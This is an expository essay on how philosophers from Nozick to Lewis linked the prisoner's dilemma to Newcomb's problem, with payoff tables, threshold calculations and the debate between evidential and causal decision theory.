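# How the prisoner's dilemma became a Newcomb problem: Nozick, Brams and David Lewis's 1979 argument

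## Newcomb's problem and Nozick's prisoner's dilemma between twins

The prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem are puzzles about rational choice. The prisoner's dilemma belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Newcomb's problem belongs to decision theory, which deals with one person choosing under uncertainty, and involves a choice that somebody else has already predicted. Between 1969 and 1979, a few philosophers and game theorists came to think that the two puzzles raise the same question if the prisoners are enough alike. The philosopher Robert Nozick first compared the puzzles using examples. The political scientist Steven Brams followed with a game-theoretic model, and the philosopher David Lewis with a step-by-step reduction of one puzzle to the other.

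### The two puzzles

Nozick (1991), in *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, tells the prisoner's dilemma with a sheriff and two people awaiting trial. Each can confess or keep quiet, and neither can hold the other to an agreement. The sentences depend on what both do:

| | II keeps quiet | II confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **I keeps quiet** | 2 years each | I serves 12, II goes free |
| **I confesses** | I goes free, II serves 12 | 10 years each |

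Keeping quiet is the cooperative move and confessing is defection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* labels each payoff with a letter. T is the "temptation" payoff for a sole defector, R the "reward" for joint cooperation, P the "punishment" for joint defection, and S the "sucker" payoff for a sole cooperator. Any two-player game with the order T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma, however far apart the payoffs are.

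If the other prisoner confesses, you get ten years for confessing and twelve for keeping quiet. If he keeps quiet, you get no prison time for confessing and two years for keeping quiet. You do better by confessing in both cases, so you should confess according to the principle of dominance, which says to choose an act over another if it has a better result in every possible state of the world. The other prisoner can reason the same way, and if you both confess, you each serve ten years when you could have served two.

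Dominance needs some restriction, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he may as well not study. His reasoning fails because studying changes his chance of passing.

Now for Newcomb's problem. You face two boxes, one containing $1,000 and the other, which is opaque, containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor with an excellent record has already guessed what you will do, and he put the million in the opaque box only if he foresaw that you would take it alone. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, make him right 90% of the time, which gives these figures:

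| | He foresaw one-boxing | He foresaw two-boxing | Conditional expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Take the opaque box** | $1,000,000 | $0 | $900,000 |
| **Take both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $101,000 |

The last column gives the average value of each act's outcomes, weighted by their probability given that you do the act. For one-boxing that is 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0. For two-boxing it is 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000. With utilities in place of dollars, this average is called conditional expected utility, and anyone who maximizes it will one-box. But the predictor has already acted, and whether or not the million is there, two-boxing pays $1,000 more, as the first two columns show.

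Whether an act is dominant depends on how we divide up the states of the world. If the two states are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", one-boxing pays $1,000,000 in the first and nothing in the second, while two-boxing pays $1,000 in the first and $1,001,000 in the second. Neither act dominates in this table, which might seem to remove the clash, but we need some reason for preferring one division to another. Schmidtz and Wright answer that dominance reasoning is safe when the chance of being in a given column does not depend on which act you choose. This leaves open what sort of dependence matters, which is the central question of Nozick's paper.

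(There is also a catch in the phrase "right 90% of the time". The philosopher Isaac Levi observed in 1975 that the natural reading concerns the probability of your choice given the prediction, whereas the calculation needs the probability of the prediction given your choice. These can differ a lot. Imagine a predictor who foresees two-boxing for 90 people out of 100 and one-boxing for the other 10, and who is right about nine tenths of each group. Eighteen people then one-box, and only nine of them find the million. The 90% in the table is the probability of the prediction given the choice.)

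Evidential decision theory, one of two schools that developed around this clash, holds that one should maximize conditional expected utility. It therefore treats an act as evidence about the state of the world. One-boxing is evidence that the opaque box contains the money, even though the choice does not put it there.

According to causal decision theory, an act should be judged by what it would bring about, not by what it is evidence for. Its defenders replace the probability of a state conditional on an act with one that reflects only the act's causal influence on the state, so a state you cannot influence has the same probability whatever you do. If p is your probability that the million is in the box, one-boxing has an expected value of p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is.

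### Nozick's argument from examples

Neither school had taken shape when Nozick wrote. William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore Radiation Laboratories in California, constructed the problem, and Nozick heard it in 1963 from Newcomb's friend Martin David Kruskal, a professor of astrophysical sciences at Princeton. Nozick published it with Newcomb's permission in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969), his contribution to a volume in honour of the philosopher Carl Hempel. He opened by wondering whether he was entitled to present a problem that someone else had constructed and that he had not solved to his own satisfaction. Most of the friends and students he had shown it to found the answer obvious but disagreed about which answer was right.

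The standard theory of the day made the case for one-boxing look strong. Leonard Savage's older framework assigns probabilities to states without reference to acts. Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) lets the probability of a state vary with the act, which resolves the case of the student and his exam. According to Schmidtz and Wright, Jeffrey had shown that one should not always choose an apparently dominant act, and four years later Nozick noticed a similar problem with choosing the act that has the highest expected utility.

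Nozick illustrated the problem with a case about a disease. A man knows that his father is one of two men, only one of whom died of a terrible inherited disease. The genes for the disease also go with a bent for academic life. The son has to choose between an academic career and an athletic one, and he would rather be an academic. But if he chooses athletics, that is some evidence that he lacks the academic bent, and so that the healthy man is his father and he will escape the disease. If the disease is bad enough, athletics has the higher conditional expected utility.

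Nozick thought it absurd to choose a career on those grounds. Nothing the son does now can change who his father is, and he will be happier as an academic whichever man it is. If he took up athletics, he would give up the career he wanted and gain only an encouraging sign.

Studying influences whether the student passes the exam, while the choice of career is only correlated with the disease. In both cases the probability of the state given one act differs from its probability given the other, and Jeffrey's formula does not distinguish them. Nozick proposed using conditional expected utility when the acts affect which state obtains, and choosing the dominant act, if there is one, when they do not, whatever the conditional probabilities are. He later conceded that his chart of the possibilities omitted cases in which an act influences a state even though the two are probabilistically independent.

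In a note, Nozick himself pointed out a weakness in the disease case. The son already knows that he prefers academic life, and that preference seems as good a sign of the academic bent as the choice would be. If so, he learns nothing reassuring about his father by choosing athletics against his inclination in order to improve his odds. Repairing the example would require an inherited tendency that appears only in actual decisions (or in the parents' genes), never in preferences, and that is probably absent even in people who decline the act for these roundabout reasons. Nozick did not see how to work out the details coherently. The weakness matters because the example can count against conditional expected utility only if the choice gives the chooser information he did not already have.

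Nozick presents the prisoner's dilemma between twins a few pages later (pp. 130–131 of the original), and Lewis credited him with it in 1979. Two brothers with the same genes play a prisoner's dilemma, and neither can affect what the other does. A gene disposes people to choose the dominant action in such situations, though a carrier may still cooperate now and then. Brother I reasons that if he defects, he almost certainly has the gene. His brother would then have it too, and would almost certainly defect. By the same reasoning, if brother I cooperates, his brother probably lacks the gene and will cooperate too.

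Nozick gives the two "almost certainties" in that chain different subscripts because the second is weaker than the first. The first is the probability that brother I has the gene, given that he defects. The second concerns his brother's behaviour, which adds the doubt about whether someone with the gene will act on it.

Suppose, for illustration, that half of all pairs of twins have the gene, and that carriers defect 95% of the time and non-carriers 5%. A brother who defects can then be 95% sure that he has the gene and 90.5% sure that his twin also defects (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05). Under the sheriff's sentences, brother I can expect 9.05 years if he confesses and 2.95 if he keeps quiet. His confidence about his twin is weaker than his confidence about the gene, but it is still enough for conditional expected utility to favour cooperation by a wide margin.

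Nozick nevertheless concludes that the brother should reject the probability argument and defect, which is the dominant action. His choice gives him information about a gene he already has or lacks, and about what his brother will do because of that gene, but it changes neither. Nozick thought this was as clear as in his companion case about a vaccine. His verdict stands even though both brothers will probably get ten years.

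Nozick was less sure about Newcomb's problem. He believed in taking both boxes, but he didn't expect his arguments to persuade convinced one-boxers, and he suspected that a proper solution would have to go much deeper than his own. He therefore challenged one-boxers who agreed that the brother should take the dominant action to name the difference between the two cases that justifies taking only one box in Newcomb's problem.

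Nozick then softened his challenge to the one-boxer. Even if the one-boxer can't find a difference between the cases, the brothers' case seems clear and Newcomb's does not, and anyone who claims they are alike ought to explain why. Nozick suggested one possible explanation. In Newcomb's problem, your act figures in the explanation of what the box contains, because the predictor decided whether to fill it based on his belief about that act. Nobody's belief about the son's career has anything to do with who his father is, and the brothers are not predicting each other in order to hand out rewards. This is a real difference, though it may not be one that should affect the decision. Nozick also admitted that the vaccine case had briefly tempted him toward the dominated act, which suggests that even the person who builds such examples can waver in his verdicts about them.

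I think it is sound to test a general rule against examples. "Always maximize conditional expected utility" is a universal claim, so a single case where it gives an answer nobody can accept is enough to refute it, or at least to require its defenders to show that the case is badly described. Nozick's examples test the rule reasonably well, but they do not establish that a prisoner's dilemma between twins has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. Showing that requires matching the acts, states and payoffs of the two problems and checking that nothing relevant is left over. Someone can agree with Nozick about the disease and the brothers and still one-box, as long as they think that being predicted makes a difference.

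### Nozick's later view

More than twenty years later Nozick had changed his mind, though he had not become a one-boxer. He presented his new view in lectures at Princeton in 1991 and in his book *The Nature of Rationality* (1993). He varied the $1,000 in the first box, which hardly anyone had thought to do. The dominance argument implies that you should two-box even when the first box holds a single dollar. If the predictor is 99% reliable, the evidential argument implies that you should one-box even when the first box holds $979,000, since the two choices have equal expected value only at $980,000. Nozick thought, though he reports no survey, that few people would follow their preferred argument to such extremes, and he concluded that nobody trusts either argument completely.

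He therefore proposed that an act has a "decision-value", a weighted sum of its expected utility as causal theorists calculate it and its expected utility as evidential theorists calculate it:

DV(A) = Wc × CEU(A) + We × EEU(A)

Nozick meant the weights Wc and We to express more than doubt about which theory is true. He held that causal and evidential reasons are both legitimate and that each deserves some weight, even in cases like the disease, where he had once thought it absurd to give evidential reasons any.

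The formula predicts that people will switch as the $1,000 grows or shrinks, but only if evidential reasons get an oddly small weight. If the weights sum to one, the predictor is 99% accurate and money is treated as utility, you should one-box whenever the first box holds less than We × $980,000, where We is the weight on evidential reasons. Somebody who two-boxes at $1,000 must give those reasons a weight of at most about a tenth of one percent, and if he switches to one-boxing at $1, the weight must be above roughly one in a million. Nozick allows the weights to vary from one type of decision to another, which eases the difficulty but makes the formula less informative about any particular choice.

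Nozick describes a prisoner's dilemma in which joint cooperation pays each player 1,000, joint defection pays each 1, a sole defector gets 1,001 and a sole cooperator gets 0. Defecting gains you exactly one unit whatever the other player does, but if you expect him to match your choice, cooperating is worth up to 999 more. Most people will feel drawn to cooperate in this game. In another of his games, joint cooperation pays 3, only slightly more than joint defection, but a sole defector gets 500 and a sole cooperator loses 200. In that game, even certainty that the other player will do as you do need not lead you to cooperate, as long as you give causal reasons some weight.

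Nozick adds a third term for symbolic utility, the value an act has because of what it stands for. Cooperating may stand for being a cooperative person, and somebody who cares about that has a reason to cooperate that is neither causal nor evidential. He argues that symbolic utility can't simply be added to the payoffs in the table, because what an act stands for depends on the whole table, including what the other player could have done. Symbolic utility can also favour defecting, which for some people stands for being rational and unsentimental, and they may value that just as highly.

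Nozick wrote that the prisoner's dilemma "parallels" Newcomb's problem, but he took no position on whether the two are identical in all essential features.

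## Brams and Davis: cooperation between players who predict each other

Nozick used the similarity between his twins and Newcomb's chooser to challenge one-boxers, while Steven Brams used it to argue that prisoners can have good reason to cooperate. Brams (1975), in *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*, starts with a method he credits to the political scientist John Ferejohn for removing the conflict in Newcomb's problem. He then treats the prisoner's dilemma as a two-sided Newcomb's problem and applies the same solution to it.

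### Ferejohn's way of listing the states

Ferejohn uses the table whose two states are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong". Neither act dominates in this table, so the decision depends on expected utility, which favours one-boxing if the predictor is accurate enough.

In *Strategic Interaction in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Marinoff points out an odd feature of the table. Nobody can say whether a prediction was correct until the player has chosen, so a player who uses the table must imagine that he has already chosen. Marinoff sees nothing unsound in this as long as the real order of events stays the same.

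A two-boxer will think it matters a good deal how the states are described, because states should describe what is not up to you. Whether the prediction is correct is partly up to you. If the million is in the box, for example, the prediction is correct if you take one box and wrong if you take both. Schmidtz and Wright say they would take both boxes if the opaque one became transparent. With the million in plain view, leaving the $1,000 behind would only make the predictor right.

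Ferejohn's states have the same probabilities whichever act you choose (90% and 10%, say), even though your act helps to settle which state obtains. The usual states concern what the predictor foresaw, which you cannot affect, but their probabilities vary with your act. Ferejohn's restatement therefore rests on the assumption that probabilistic independence is the kind that matters, which a causal theorist denies. It expresses the one-boxer's view neatly but gives a two-boxer no new reason to change his mind. Benford and David Wolpert (2010) later formalized the dispute, tracing the two recommendations to incompatible models of how choice and prediction are connected.

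### From one predictor to two

The chooser in Newcomb's problem can end up with $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000 or nothing. These are the T, R, P and S of a prisoner's dilemma, in the right order. What is missing is a second player with something at stake, since the predictor gains and loses nothing. Brams calls the prisoner's dilemma a "symmetricized" version of Newcomb's problem, because both players now face the payoffs that only the chooser faced before. Schmidtz and Wright set out a prisoner's dilemma with the same sums:

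| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | $1,000,000 each | You get $0, partner $1,001,000 |
| **You defect** | You get $1,001,000, partner $0 | $1,000 each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, your payoffs exactly match those of the chooser in Newcomb's problem, with your partner's cooperation in place of a prediction that you will one-box. The same is true for your partner, so each of you is both chooser and predictor.

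Newcomb's predictor moves first, whereas the prisoners have no fixed order. Marinoff argues that this difference doesn't undermine the comparison. The payoffs don't depend on who moves first, so each prisoner can suppose that the other has already chosen. They can't both be right, but neither contradicts himself by supposing it.

Brams casts one player as a leader and the other as a follower, and assumes that each can predict the other. If the follower predicts well and answers in kind, the leader can expect cooperation to meet cooperation and defection to meet defection. How well must he predict? Take payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 for T, R, P and S, and let p be the probability that the two moves match, whichever move the leader makes. The conditional expected values are:

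- Cooperating: 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p
- Defecting: 2p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 2p

Cooperating comes out ahead when p is above 0.75. At 0.9, for instance, it is worth 2.8 and defecting 2.2. With letters in place of numbers, the condition is

p > (T − S) / [(T − S) + (R − P)]

The numbers are only an illustration, and the general condition is a rearrangement of one Marinoff derives. According to Marinoff, Brams's own result is that each player cooperates only if they are likely enough to predict the other correctly.

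T − S is always larger than R − P, so the threshold is always above one half, by an amount that depends on the game. It is 0.6 for the sentences in Nozick's sheriff story. For the million-dollar table above it is 0.5005, so a partner who predicts barely better than a coin toss would be accurate enough. In Nozick's game where a sole defector wins 500 and a sole cooperator loses 200, it is over 0.99.

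These figures depend on the sizes of the payoffs. The order of the four outcomes is enough to show that defection dominates, but not to calculate a threshold. The threshold also depends on how money translates into utility. Marinoff finds that if utility grows with the logarithm of the money, and receiving nothing has a utility of zero, the threshold in Newcomb's problem rises from just over one half to two thirds.

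### The link to metagames

Brams presented his solution as consistent with an earlier one by the game theorist Nigel Howard in *Paradoxes of Rationality* (1971). In what Howard called a metagame, a player picks a policy for responding to the other's choice. The prisoner's dilemma allows four such policies: always cooperate, always defect, imitate the other player, or do the opposite.

Letting one player have policies does not help. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the only equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone) is still mutual defection. Howard's solution appears one level up, where the second player chooses a policy for responding to the first player's policy. There are sixteen of these, and one of them is to cooperate with an imitator and defect against everybody else. With the payoffs from before, it produces these results:

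| First player's policy | Second player's reply | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Defect | 1 | 4 |
| Imitate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| Do the opposite | Defect | 1 | 4 |
| Always defect | Defect | 2 | 2 |

The first player does best by imitating the second, and then both cooperate. The second player can't improve on his policy, which already gives the best reply to each of the first player's four policies, so mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium.

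It is less clear how Howard's metagame applies to two prisoners in separate cells, who can't observe each other's policies. Brams added probabilities, showing that if each player can predict the other well enough, ordinary expected-utility reasoning leads to the outcome Howard had found.

Some of the difficulties with metagames remain, though. If one player's policy is to copy the other, and the other's is to do the opposite of the first, they cannot both carry out their policies, and Howard had to arrange his games in strict levels to avoid such pairings. The Stanford Encyclopedia asks how the players would decide who imitates and who reciprocates, and why anyone should expect the other to keep to his policy when he would do better by ignoring it. Marinoff similarly argues that if the metagame argument convinces one prisoner to cooperate, it may equally convince the other to take advantage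 of him.

### Does the follower respond, or only resemble the leader?

The word "follower" suggests somebody who reacts. If the follower sees the leader's move before making his own, the leader's choice can influence his, and even a causal theorist will take that into account. But the two choices are then no longer independent.

Seeing the leader's move also gives the follower no reason to match it, because the follower gets more by defecting whatever the leader has done. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites David Hume's story of two farmers whose corn ripens on different days. Neither helps with the other's harvest because the one who receives help first would have no reason to return it, and both lose their crops. A leader who can think one step ahead will therefore defect. Cooperation requires the follower to be committed to matching the leader's move, and the ability to predict that move doesn't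 commit him to matching it. Newcomb's predictor fills the box according to a rule and has no money of his own at stake, whereas a follower who foresees cooperation can collect the temptation payoff by defecting.

The case changes if the follower doesn't see the leader's choice but has predicted it, or simply thinks the way the leader does. The choices are then causally independent again, and the leader's cooperation is only evidence that the follower will cooperate, as with Nozick's twins. Evidential theorists can accept Brams's conclusion on that basis, but causal theorists can't. Lewis later argued for defection however alike the partners are.

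Causal decision theory can require different moves in two cases with the same matching probability. In the first case, your partner sees and copies your move 60% of the time and otherwise tosses a coin, so your moves match 80% of the time whatever you do. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, cooperating has an expected value of 2.6 and defecting 2.4, so you should cooperate under both evidential and causal decision theory. In the second case, your partner never sees your move but matches it 80% of the time because you had the same upbringing. The conditional expected values are still 2.6 and 2.4, but defecting now gets you one unit more whatever he has decided, so the causal theorist defects.

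People are often unsure which of these situations they are in. Schmidtz and Wright think that somebody who can't rule out influencing the prediction has a reason to one-box, and likewise a prisoner who suspects that his partner may somehow be reacting to him has a reason to cooperate. A causal theorist can accept this reason, but it disappears once the prisoner is certain that the choices are independent.

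Brams also discussed arms races and "tragedy of the commons" situations, in which people overuse a shared resource. Players in these situations can more easily respond to each other's choices. Collins (2022), in *The Prisoner's Dilemma Paradox*, observes that countries deciding on carbon emissions, or neighbouring petrol stations setting prices, can react later to what the others did. This gives them a good reason for restraint, but the reason depends on repeated play, so two prisoners who choose once don't have it.

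### Rapoport's reply

In the same issue, the journal printed *Comment on Brams's Discussion of Newcomb's Paradox*, a response by the game theorist Anatol Rapoport (1975). According to Marinoff, Rapoport raised the difficulty of working out the probabilities that Brams's solution needs.

Marinoff's own discussion shows how serious this is for a single game. Newcomb's chooser can rely on the predictor's long record, but two prisoners who meet only once have no such record and are forbidden to talk. Each has to guess how likely the other is to think as he does. Even if both are willing to cooperate with a like-minded partner, both will defect if each puts the chance of having one below one half. Their guesses also depend on each other, because whether each prisoner cooperates depends partly on how likely he thinks the other is to cooperate.

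This leaves the threshold formula intact but limits who can use it. Identical twins, or people who have watched each other make many such decisions, may have reason to assign p a high value, but two strangers usually don't.

### Davis's argument from symmetry

In "Prisoners, Paradox, and Rationality" (1977), the philosopher Lawrence Davis gave an argument for cooperation that tries not to rely on a track record. He assumed that both prisoners are rational, face the same payoffs, and know this about each other. The rational choice for one is then also the rational choice for the other, so they will choose alike. This rules out the outcomes in which only one cooperates. Both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection, so each should cooperate.

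The idea was about ten years old. J. V. Howard's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988) traces it to Rapoport's *Two-Person Game Theory* (1966), though Rapoport did not press it and later preferred Nigel Howard's metagames. Davis took it more seriously and defended it again in 1985. He held that cooperation is rational only in some cases, and *Common Knowledge and Davis's Argument from Symmetry in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995) describes his conclusion as holding "under certain conditions".

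Davis sets p in the matching formula at 1, which is above the threshold in every prisoner's dilemma. Collins gives a weaker version in which the prisoners only probably match. In his example, each prisoner serves one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, he goes free and his partner serves ten. Silence has the shorter expected sentence if the chance of a match is above about 71%.

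Collins rejects both versions. Suppose Andrea is sure that Bryan will match her and so decides to stay silent. She can now see that confessing instead would save her a year and wouldn't cause Bryan to confess too. Silence is therefore unstable as a rational choice. Davis's defenders can answer that Bryan is equally rational and will have the same second thoughts. But Andrea's switch would then only be evidence of what Bryan will do, since she still can't affect him.

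Collins also says that the 71% figure depends on the false assumption that one prisoner's decision is conditional on the other's. This goes too far, because a probability can be conditional on an act without the act causing anything, as it is for Nozick's twins. An evidential theorist can calculate the figure while accepting that the prisoners are causally independent, but the theorist still has to defend using it to decide what to do.

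Davis's argument has a more basic weakness. Even if both prisoners will reach the same answer, it doesn't follow that the answer is to cooperate. If defecting is rational, both will defect. Two good students who do the same sum will get the same result, but neither can choose what that result is. Davis also needs the premise that a prisoner may treat "we both cooperate" and "we both defect" as his two options. A two-boxer will reply that the prisoner's only options are to cooperate or to defect, because he doesn't choose his partner's move.

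## Lewis's argument of 1979

In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), David Lewis argued that a prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner. He thought that calling the two puzzles "related" understated the connection. He agreed with two-boxers that a prisoner doesn't choose his partner's move.

### From a predictor to a fellow prisoner

Lewis replaces the prison sentences with boxes of money. Two people sit apart, each within reach of a transparent box containing $1,000. To defect, you take the box and keep the money. Lewis calls this "ratting", because he considers it rational. If you leave the box alone, you get nothing for doing so, but your partner receives $1,000,000 in an opaque box. His choice has the same effect on you, so what you end up with is the sum of a million that depends on him and a thousand that depends on you:

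| Your winnings | Partner leaves his thousand | Partner takes his thousand |
|---|---|---|
| **You leave yours** | $1,000,000 + $0 | $0 + $0 |
| **You take yours** | $1,000,000 + $1,000 | $0 + $1,000 |

Your decision problem comes down to three conditions:

1. You are offered a thousand, which you can take or leave.
2. You may also get a million, but nothing you do now affects whether you get it.
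3. You get the million if and only if your partner does not take his thousand.

Conditions 1 and 2 also hold for the chooser in Newcomb's problem. Instead of condition 3, Newcomb's problem has the condition that he gets the million if and only if somebody predicts that he will leave the thousand. Lewis rewrites this condition in stages until it becomes condition 3.

Lewis first argues that a prediction needn't come before what it predicts, since people say that a new scientific theory "predicts" observations made long before it. The predictor could make up his mind while you choose, or even afterwards, provided that your choice can't affect him. Predicting early is just a good way to ensure this. It therefore doesn't matter which prisoner chooses first.

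Next, Lewis drops the requirement that anyone make a prediction. A computer could analyse you and send a pulse of current to a machine that puts the money in the box, without anybody forming a belief about what you will do. The problem needs only a "potentially predictive process", one whose outcome *could* warrant a prediction that you will leave the thousand. Nozick had wondered whether it matters that the predictor fills the box because of a belief about your act, but for Lewis it makes no difference to your decision.

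The best process of this kind is simulation. To find out whether you will take your thousand, someone could make a replica of you, put it in a replica of your predicament and see what it does. Its choice is evidence about yours even if nobody observes it. The condition then becomes that you get the million if and only if your replica leaves its thousand. The replica might be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a working scale model, a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus. Its material doesn't matter, and it need not be perfectly accurate.

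The easiest replica to find is another person in the same predicament, such as your fellow prisoner. When he is the replica, the condition is the prisoner's condition 3 again.

Some stages of Lewis's argument make Newcomb's problem more general by dropping the requirements that the prediction come first and that the predictor hold beliefs. Others pick out special cases by bringing in a replica and then a fellow prisoner. The argument therefore places the prisoner's dilemma within a broad family of Newcomb problems, but it doesn't turn every Newcomb problem into a prisoner's dilemma.

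### How alike must the prisoners be?

Most prisoners are poor replicas of each other. Lewis thought this hardly mattered, because the two ways of reasoning about Newcomb's problem conflict even when the predictive process is barely better than chance.

Let A be your confidence that your partner will match you if you take your thousand, and B your confidence that he will match you if you leave it. Count the million as 1 and the thousand as r, the ratio of their values. If you leave the thousand, you get the million when he matches you, which is worth B. If you take it, you have r for certain, plus the million when he fails to match you, which is worth r + (1 − A). Leaving the thousand has the higher conditional expected utility when

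B > r + (1 − A)

or, after adding A to both sides and halving, when

(A + B)/2 > (1 + r)/2

Lewis calls the left-hand side average estimated reliability. If value is proportional to money, r is 0.001 and the threshold is again 0.5005. Even if the thousand is worth a tenth as much to you as the million, the threshold only rises to 0.55.

If A and B are both 0.6, leaving the thousand is worth $600,000 and taking it is worth $401,000. If you think your partner will probably take his thousand whatever you do, so that A is 0.9 and B is 0.2, leaving yours is worth $200,000 and taking it is worth $101,000. Conditional expected utility still favours cooperating, even though you expect him to match your cooperation only one time in five.

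This looks less odd if we rewrite the condition as B − (1 − A) > r. The left-hand side is how much leaving the thousand raises your confidence of getting the million. In the last example, that confidence rises from 10% to 20%, and with these payoffs a rise of more than a tenth of a percentage point is enough. By contrast, a partner who takes his thousand 99% of the time regardless will nearly always match a defector, but your choice is no evidence of his. A is 0.99 and B is 0.01, so their average is exactly one half and the condition fails.

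Lewis deals with the extremes in his footnotes. Your partner might be a near-perfect replica, like Nozick's twin. Or he might fall below the threshold because he is too unlike you, because you both tend to choose at random, or because r is high. Evidential and causal reasoning then both favour defecting. Lewis thought that even this "non-problem" could count as a version of Newcomb's problem, because it meets the same conditions. Davis's prisoners match because they are both rational, but Lewis pointed out that two people prone to the same sorts of irrationality would match too.

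The averaging works because taking the thousand gains you the same amount whatever your partner does. In Collins's prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, confessing saves you one year if your partner stays silent and five if he confesses. If A is 0.9 and B is 0.6, you can expect 4.5 years for confessing and 4.6 for silence, so confessing is slightly better. If A is 0.6 and B is 0.9, you can expect 3 years for confessing and 1.9 for silence, so silence is better. The average of A and B is 0.75 in both cases, so here you need to know A and B separately.

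### Lewis's verdict and the start of causal decision theory

If Lewis is right that the prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem, someone who one-boxes because one-boxers usually get the million should, for the same reason, cooperate with a partner who thinks the same way, and someone who two-boxes should defect. His argument doesn't settle which pair of choices is right.

Lewis would two-box and defect. He thought it rational to defect "no matter how much alike the two partners may be", and however certain they are of deciding alike. Your partner would make the same choice whether you defected or not, he reasoned, so you are better off defecting. To people who refused to trust their intuitions about cases as outlandish as Newcomb's, he replied that prisoner's dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life".

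The formal version of this reasoning began with a letter that the philosopher Robert Stalnaker wrote to Lewis in May 1972, which appeared in print as *Letter to David Lewis* (1980). Stalnaker proposed calculating expected utility from the probabilities of conditionals:

u(A) = P(A > S₁) × U(S₁) + … + P(A > Sₙ) × U(Sₙ)

Here A > S means "if I did A, S would happen". Jeffrey's formula instead uses the probability of S given A, which can be high merely because A is a sign of S. Stalnaker wrote that "only an ostrich" would count such a sign as a reason for doing A.

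He had just discovered Nozick's paper. His formula recommends taking both boxes, and he added that anyone who has done so should bet that the million isn't there. If they had taken one box, they should have bet that it was. But they have no reason to regret their choice, because choosing differently would have changed only the fair betting odds, not the contents of the box.

Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed Stalnaker's idea and published it in 1978. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they distinguished an act's value as news, V, from how effectively it brings about what the agent wants, U. They also observed that a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins is a Newcomb problem for each twin. Lewis's 1979 paper added the step-by-step derivation and showed how little alike the two prisoners need to be.

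In 1981 Lewis published a version of causal decision theory, which Gallow compares with its rivals in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*. Lewis's theory uses "dependency hypotheses", each of which specifies whether and how the things you care about depend causally on what you do now. In Lewis's dilemma only two matter: either you will get the million whatever you do, or you will not get it whatever you do. You weight them by how probable you think they are, without conditioning on your act. Taking the thousand leaves you $1,000 better off under both.

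Lewis's argument depends heavily on how we understand "would". Suppose you two-boxed against a perfect predictor and left with $1,000. Gallow points out that many people can hear two opposite statements as true: if you had one-boxed, you would have found a million, and if you had one-boxed, you would have found nothing. The first is what philosophers call a backtracking counterfactual, because you reach it by reasoning back from the imagined choice to the earlier prediction that would have gone with it. You reach the second by changing only your choice and whatever it influences, which is how causal theorists read "would". "If I had cooperated, my twin would have cooperated too" is also a backtracking counterfactual, so Lewis gives it no weight even when the match is certain.

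### Why defectors end up poorer

In Lewis's game, like-minded cooperators usually get a million each, and like-minded defectors get a thousand each. One-boxers make the same comparison in Newcomb's problem, and ask two-boxers why they aren't rich if they are so smart. Lewis replied in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because the predictor had reserved it for people who would choose irrationally, so there was no million in front of two-boxers when they chose. He quoted Gibbard and Harper's moral that if somebody predicts behaviour well and richly rewards predicted irrationality, then irrationality will be richly rewarded.

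In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow (2019) illustrates the point with two transparent cups. The right-hand cup always holds $10, and the left-hand one holds $100 only if the predictor foresaw that the contestant would leave the $10. Fred sees $100 in his left-hand cup, takes it and leaves the $10. He ends up richer than Erica, whose left-hand cup is empty, but only because he had more money in front of him, and leaving the $10 was still a mistake. A one-boxer can object that Fred and Erica could see that they faced different choices, whereas people facing the opaque box all have the same evidence. The two-boxer answers that people with the same evidence can still have different opportunities.

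Lewis didn't expect his reply to convert anyone. He asked whether both sides could at least agree that a predictor can reward irrationality, whatever rationality turns out to be, and he regretfully concluded that they could not. His argument concerns a predictor who announces that he will leave the million for whichever choice is irrational by evidential standards. If that choice is one-boxing, one-boxers can expect the million, which makes one-boxing rational by those standards after all. The same happens if it is two-boxing. If neither choice is irrational, he never leaves the million, so two-boxing is better by $1,000 and one-boxing is irrational after all. No such predictor is possible, so an evidential theorist can consistently deny that anyone could be richly rewarded for irrationality, except by surprise.

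Lewis called this a standoff, which seems right insofar as neither side can win the argument by counting money. The two sides disagree about whether a million that you expect but do nothing to bring about counts in favour of your choice.

### Leslie's double

The philosopher John Leslie, in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw* (1991), took up Lewis's replicas but thought they showed that one should cooperate. Leslie imagines walking up to what looks like a giant mirror and touching flesh instead of glass. The universe is deterministic and symmetrical, and a double on the other side does whatever he does. If Leslie kills a bird with a stone, his double kills a second bird in the other half. Leslie doesn't cause the second death, because his double throws the stone that kills that bird, but he can make certain of it by throwing his own. He insists that this is more than having evidence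 that the second bird will die, and he calls it "quasi-causing".

Leslie then plays Lewis's game against a computer replica of himself, for minutes of freedom instead of dollars. After biting his tongue and waving his arms to check that the replica copies him, he thinks it is sensible not to confess. To explain what is wrong with the dominance argument, he replaces the replica with an actor who tries to imitate him and occasionally fails. He argues that nobody would confess just because confessing earns more minutes whichever button the actor pushes, since the actor will probably push the same button as the player. Leslie thinks quasi-causing is as good as causing for this purpose.

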